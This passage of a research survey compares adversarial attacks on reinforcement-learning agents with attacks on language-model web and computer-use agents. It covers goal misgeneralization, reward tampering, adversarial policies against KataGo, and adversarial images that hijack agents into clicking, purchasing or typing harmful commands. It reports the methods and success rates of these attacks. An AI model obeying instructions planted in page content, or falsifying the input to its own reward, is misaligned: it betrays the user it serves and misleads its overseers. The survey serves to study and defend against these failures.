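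A perfect illusory attack would deceive an ideal reasoner too, so falling for one isn't evidence that an agent lacks a goal. Carrying on after observations that obviously contradict each other is more informative, but only if the agent has a memory and had some reason to learn to check for contradictions. Ordinary training gives it no such reason, because the observations are always true. The detector in these experiments was a separate program, so its success shows that the contradictions were detectable but not that the victims could detect them. Memory alone doesn't seem to be enough, since it didn't protect the Ant agent that Zhang and colleagues trained without an adversary.

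### Wrong goals learned in training

An agent can also do the wrong thing competently when its observations are accurate. Langosco and colleagues defined this failure, *goal misgeneralization*, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) restates their definition, in which an agent that earned a high reward in training earns a low one in a new environment but still acts capably, as if optimizing for something else. The goal it appears to pursue is its *behavioral objective*. This can happen when some other goal would have produced much the same behavior throughout training. For example, if the prize was always in cell 4, "reach the prize" and "reach cell 4" earned the same reward, and the agent may have learned either.

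A steered agent looks much like an agent with a misgeneralized goal. The composite policy is capable, earns little of the victim's reward and appears to pursue the attacker's goal. But when the false observations stopped, the robots attacked by Yin and colleagues returned to their own task. An agent with a misgeneralized goal already receives true observations, so it keeps pursuing the wrong goal. A steered agent's apparent goal also changes with the attacker.

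Observation attacks and goal misgeneralization need different remedies. Tamper-proof sensors would stop an observation attack but would not correct a misgeneralized goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which draws on Langosco and colleagues and on Shah and colleagues (2022), similarly separates goal misgeneralization from incompetence in a new environment. If an agent plans with a learned model of the world, improving that model should reduce incompetence, but it could also make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

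Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training can reduce goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) chooses training environments by *regret*, the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible in that environment. In theory, training an agent to nearly minimize its largest regret prevents misgeneralization, which nearly maximizing its average return does not guarantee. In grid worlds, agents trained on randomly varied environments misgeneralized. Regret-based training was more robust but didn't always find the policy the theory calls for.

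False observations could also help diagnose a misgeneralized goal. A tester could show the corridor agent a false prize in cell 2 and see whether it goes there or to cell 4. The false image would have to clearly show a different scene, since a tiny perturbation might steer the agent without revealing which feature it follows.

### Agents that falsify their own reward's input

In the attacks described so far, an outsider deceives the agent. Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), study an agent that falsifies the observations its reward depends on. In their grid world, the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest observation of a goal area. The agent can earn more by changing how the area appears to the reward function than by doing the intended task. They trace the incentive along a chain of causes:

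$$A_1\rightarrow\Theta_2^O\rightarrow O_2\rightarrow R_2 .$$

In input tampering, the agent's action $A_1$ changes $\Theta_2^O$, the relationship between the true state and the observation, which changes the observation $O_2$ and therefore the reward $R_2$. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes this from wireheading, in which the agent rewrites the code of its reward function, and from feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the people who train a reward model.

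Reward tampering would reveal more about an agent's goals than steering does. If an agent found new ways to falsify the input to its reward whenever its surroundings changed, that would be good evidence that it was pursuing the measured reward. If it only repeated a trick that had raised its reward in training, a learned mapping from observations to actions would explain its behavior equally well.

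### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

A more capable agent might better resist an attack that exploits faulty perception or judgment, as Lin and colleagues suggested after comparing two kinds of Atari agent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) provides a much harder test of this idea by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

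The opponent makes only legal moves, so KataGo always receives the true board. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an attack by Lan and colleagues that added two moves to the board. KataGo's input includes recent moves, so the altered board implied that KataGo had just chosen a bad move. An agent with memory might detect this kind of contradiction.

KataGo chooses a move by searching ahead, and each position it examines counts as one visit. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays better than any human, yet the opponent won 97 percent of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move, the opponent still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the opponent took 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The opponent wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it, but otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

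KataGo's network also estimates its chance of winning, and for most of a lost game that estimate is above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. This fits an agent that is trying to win but misjudges the position, as does the fact that more search helps somewhat. However, KataGo sees the true board, so the error is in its evaluation and not in its observations. Go is also a zero-sum game, so beating KataGo is the same as minimizing its return, and the result doesn't show that an opponent could steer KataGo to any position it chose.

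In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made positions from the ring attack to its training. The researchers trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense, and built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of network. Each defense did well against the original attack, so the researchers trained new opponents to play against the defended programs.

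| Defense | New opponent's strategy | Victim's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, trained as part of the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
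| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks are variations on the old one. KataGo's developer says this about the separately trained ring attack and the attack on the vision transformer in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which a novice picks up quickly.

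Superhuman skill therefore didn't make these programs robust, but extra search and adversarial training made them harder to beat. The separately trained opponent almost stopped winning when the victim searched eight times as much. The experiments don't show that weaker programs would have done better. An opponent trained against the latest KataGo network did poorly against a much earlier version, which suggests that an agent's weaknesses change as it improves.

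### Images that redirect language-model agents

Some language-model agents operate a web browser or a whole computer. They receive a typed request and a screenshot, and output clicks or commands. For *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) built 200 tasks in which a malicious user of a website tries to redirect such an agent. In the image attacks, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 256 in one picture that took up less than 5 percent of the page.

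Many of these agents use a captioner, a separate model that describes pictures in words. Wu and colleagues had white-box access to the captioner and used PGD to make it output text they chose. This text appeared in 92 percent of captions. An agent based on GPT-4o then carried out the attacker's goal in 31 percent of tasks, and one based on the older GPT-4V did so in 67 percent. When the agent had no captioner and the attacker had to rely on substitute models, the rate for GPT-4o was 10 percent.

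Their tasks include both false beliefs and changed goals. In "illusioning" tasks, the attacker misrepresents details such as a product's color or price, and the agent can go wrong while still trying to do what the user asked. In "goal misdirection" tasks, the attacker makes the agent do something else, such as post a comment, which a false belief about the product doesn't explain.

Checking an agent's actions helps only if the check uses information that the attacker hasn't corrupted. Wu and colleagues also gave the agent an evaluator that reviews its work and can trigger a second attempt. The evaluator lowered the attack's success rate from 31 to 25 percent with a true caption, but raised it to 36 percent with the attacker's caption. Searching over several possible actions had a similar effect, with success rates of 26 percent for the true caption and 38 percent for the attacker's.

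Reported success rates are higher for 2026 attacks on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) perturbs a product image so that agents choose that product, and reports an average success rate of 83.7 percent. Two of the models it attacks reason explicitly before acting.

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) describe WebMirage, an attack with an average success rate of 91.9 percent. Agents refer to items on a page by labels such as "3", which change when the page loads differently. The attacker therefore optimizes the image over many rearranged pages, using the item's current label as the target each time. The attacker also leaves out of the target output any words that don't affect the browser, which shortens it by 87 percent. The 91.9 percent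 figure comes from page layouts used in this optimization, so it doesn't measure success on unfamiliar layouts.

When Han and colleagues counted only actions that the browser carried out, an adapted version of the attack by Wu and colleagues succeeded just 9 to 16 percent of the time. The victim models and goals were different, so this doesn't refute the original figures, but it does show that the measured success rate depends heavily on whether researchers count words or actions.

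The agents attacked in WebMirage behaved much as expected under the false-belief reading. When the attacker's item was irrelevant to the user's request, they chose it in only 2 to 3 percent of cases, so the image didn't simply force a click. One agent chose the item 90 percent of the time and completed the purchase or booking in 87 percent of all runs, apparently treating the item as what the user wanted. But the competing items were also plausible matches, so the later pages may have given it little reason to reconsider.

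Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *AgentHijack* that fits the mapping reading better. They placed a patch on a web page to make computer-using agents type a harmful command, and tested five models in 600 cases. The models output the command in 84.5 percent of cases, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47 percent, and the intended damage occurred in 20.3 percent. In one case, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. It is hard to think of a false belief about the page that would make copying the file a sensible step in that installation.

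The patch worked in 11 of 12 tests at its trained position but in none of 96 tests at eight nearby positions. A picture that misled the agent through its meaning should still work after a small shift, so the patch seems to exploit the numbers that reach the network. All of the user's tasks already involved opening a terminal, so the attacker had to change what the agent typed more than the kind of action it took.

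These studies also give mixed evidence on how capability affects an agent's vulnerability. Wu and colleagues found that, across models and settings, agents that did better on ordinary tasks were generally easier to hijack, perhaps because carrying out the attacker's goal also takes skill. GPT-4o was an exception. Liu and colleagues found that the attack caused damage in 56 percent of cases with a small Qwen model and 14 percent with a larger one from the same family, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

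### Where the comparison with reinforcement-learning agents breaks down

The basic mechanism is the same in both cases, and in both, producing the right output at one step doesn't guarantee the intended outcome. An agent that finishes the user's task while also serving the attacker is as hard to spot as a robot that keeps earning reward while breaking a safety rule.

A single deception can last longer against a web agent than against CopyCAT's victim. CopyCAT has to add a mask at every step, because the victim goes back to its own policy as soon as the masks stop. A web agent remembers what it has done and works toward intermediate aims, so one misleading image can make it complete a whole purchase. The attacker's image is also a real part of the page, whereas a pure observation attack leaves the environment unchanged.

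For the two readings, the most important difference between Atari agents and language-model agents is where their goals come from. An Atari agent's goal, if it has one, is fixed in its weights, and its screen contains only evidence about the game. A language-model agent receives its goal as text, alongside web content that may contain other instructions. An attacker can therefore change what the agent is trying to do as well as what it takes to be true, which neither reading of a steered Atari agent accounts for. Developers can respond by training the model to prioritize the user's instructions over anything it reads on a page. Wu and colleagues suspect that such training explains why GPT-4o resisted their attack better than GPT-4V, although the attack still succeeded in almost a third of tasks.
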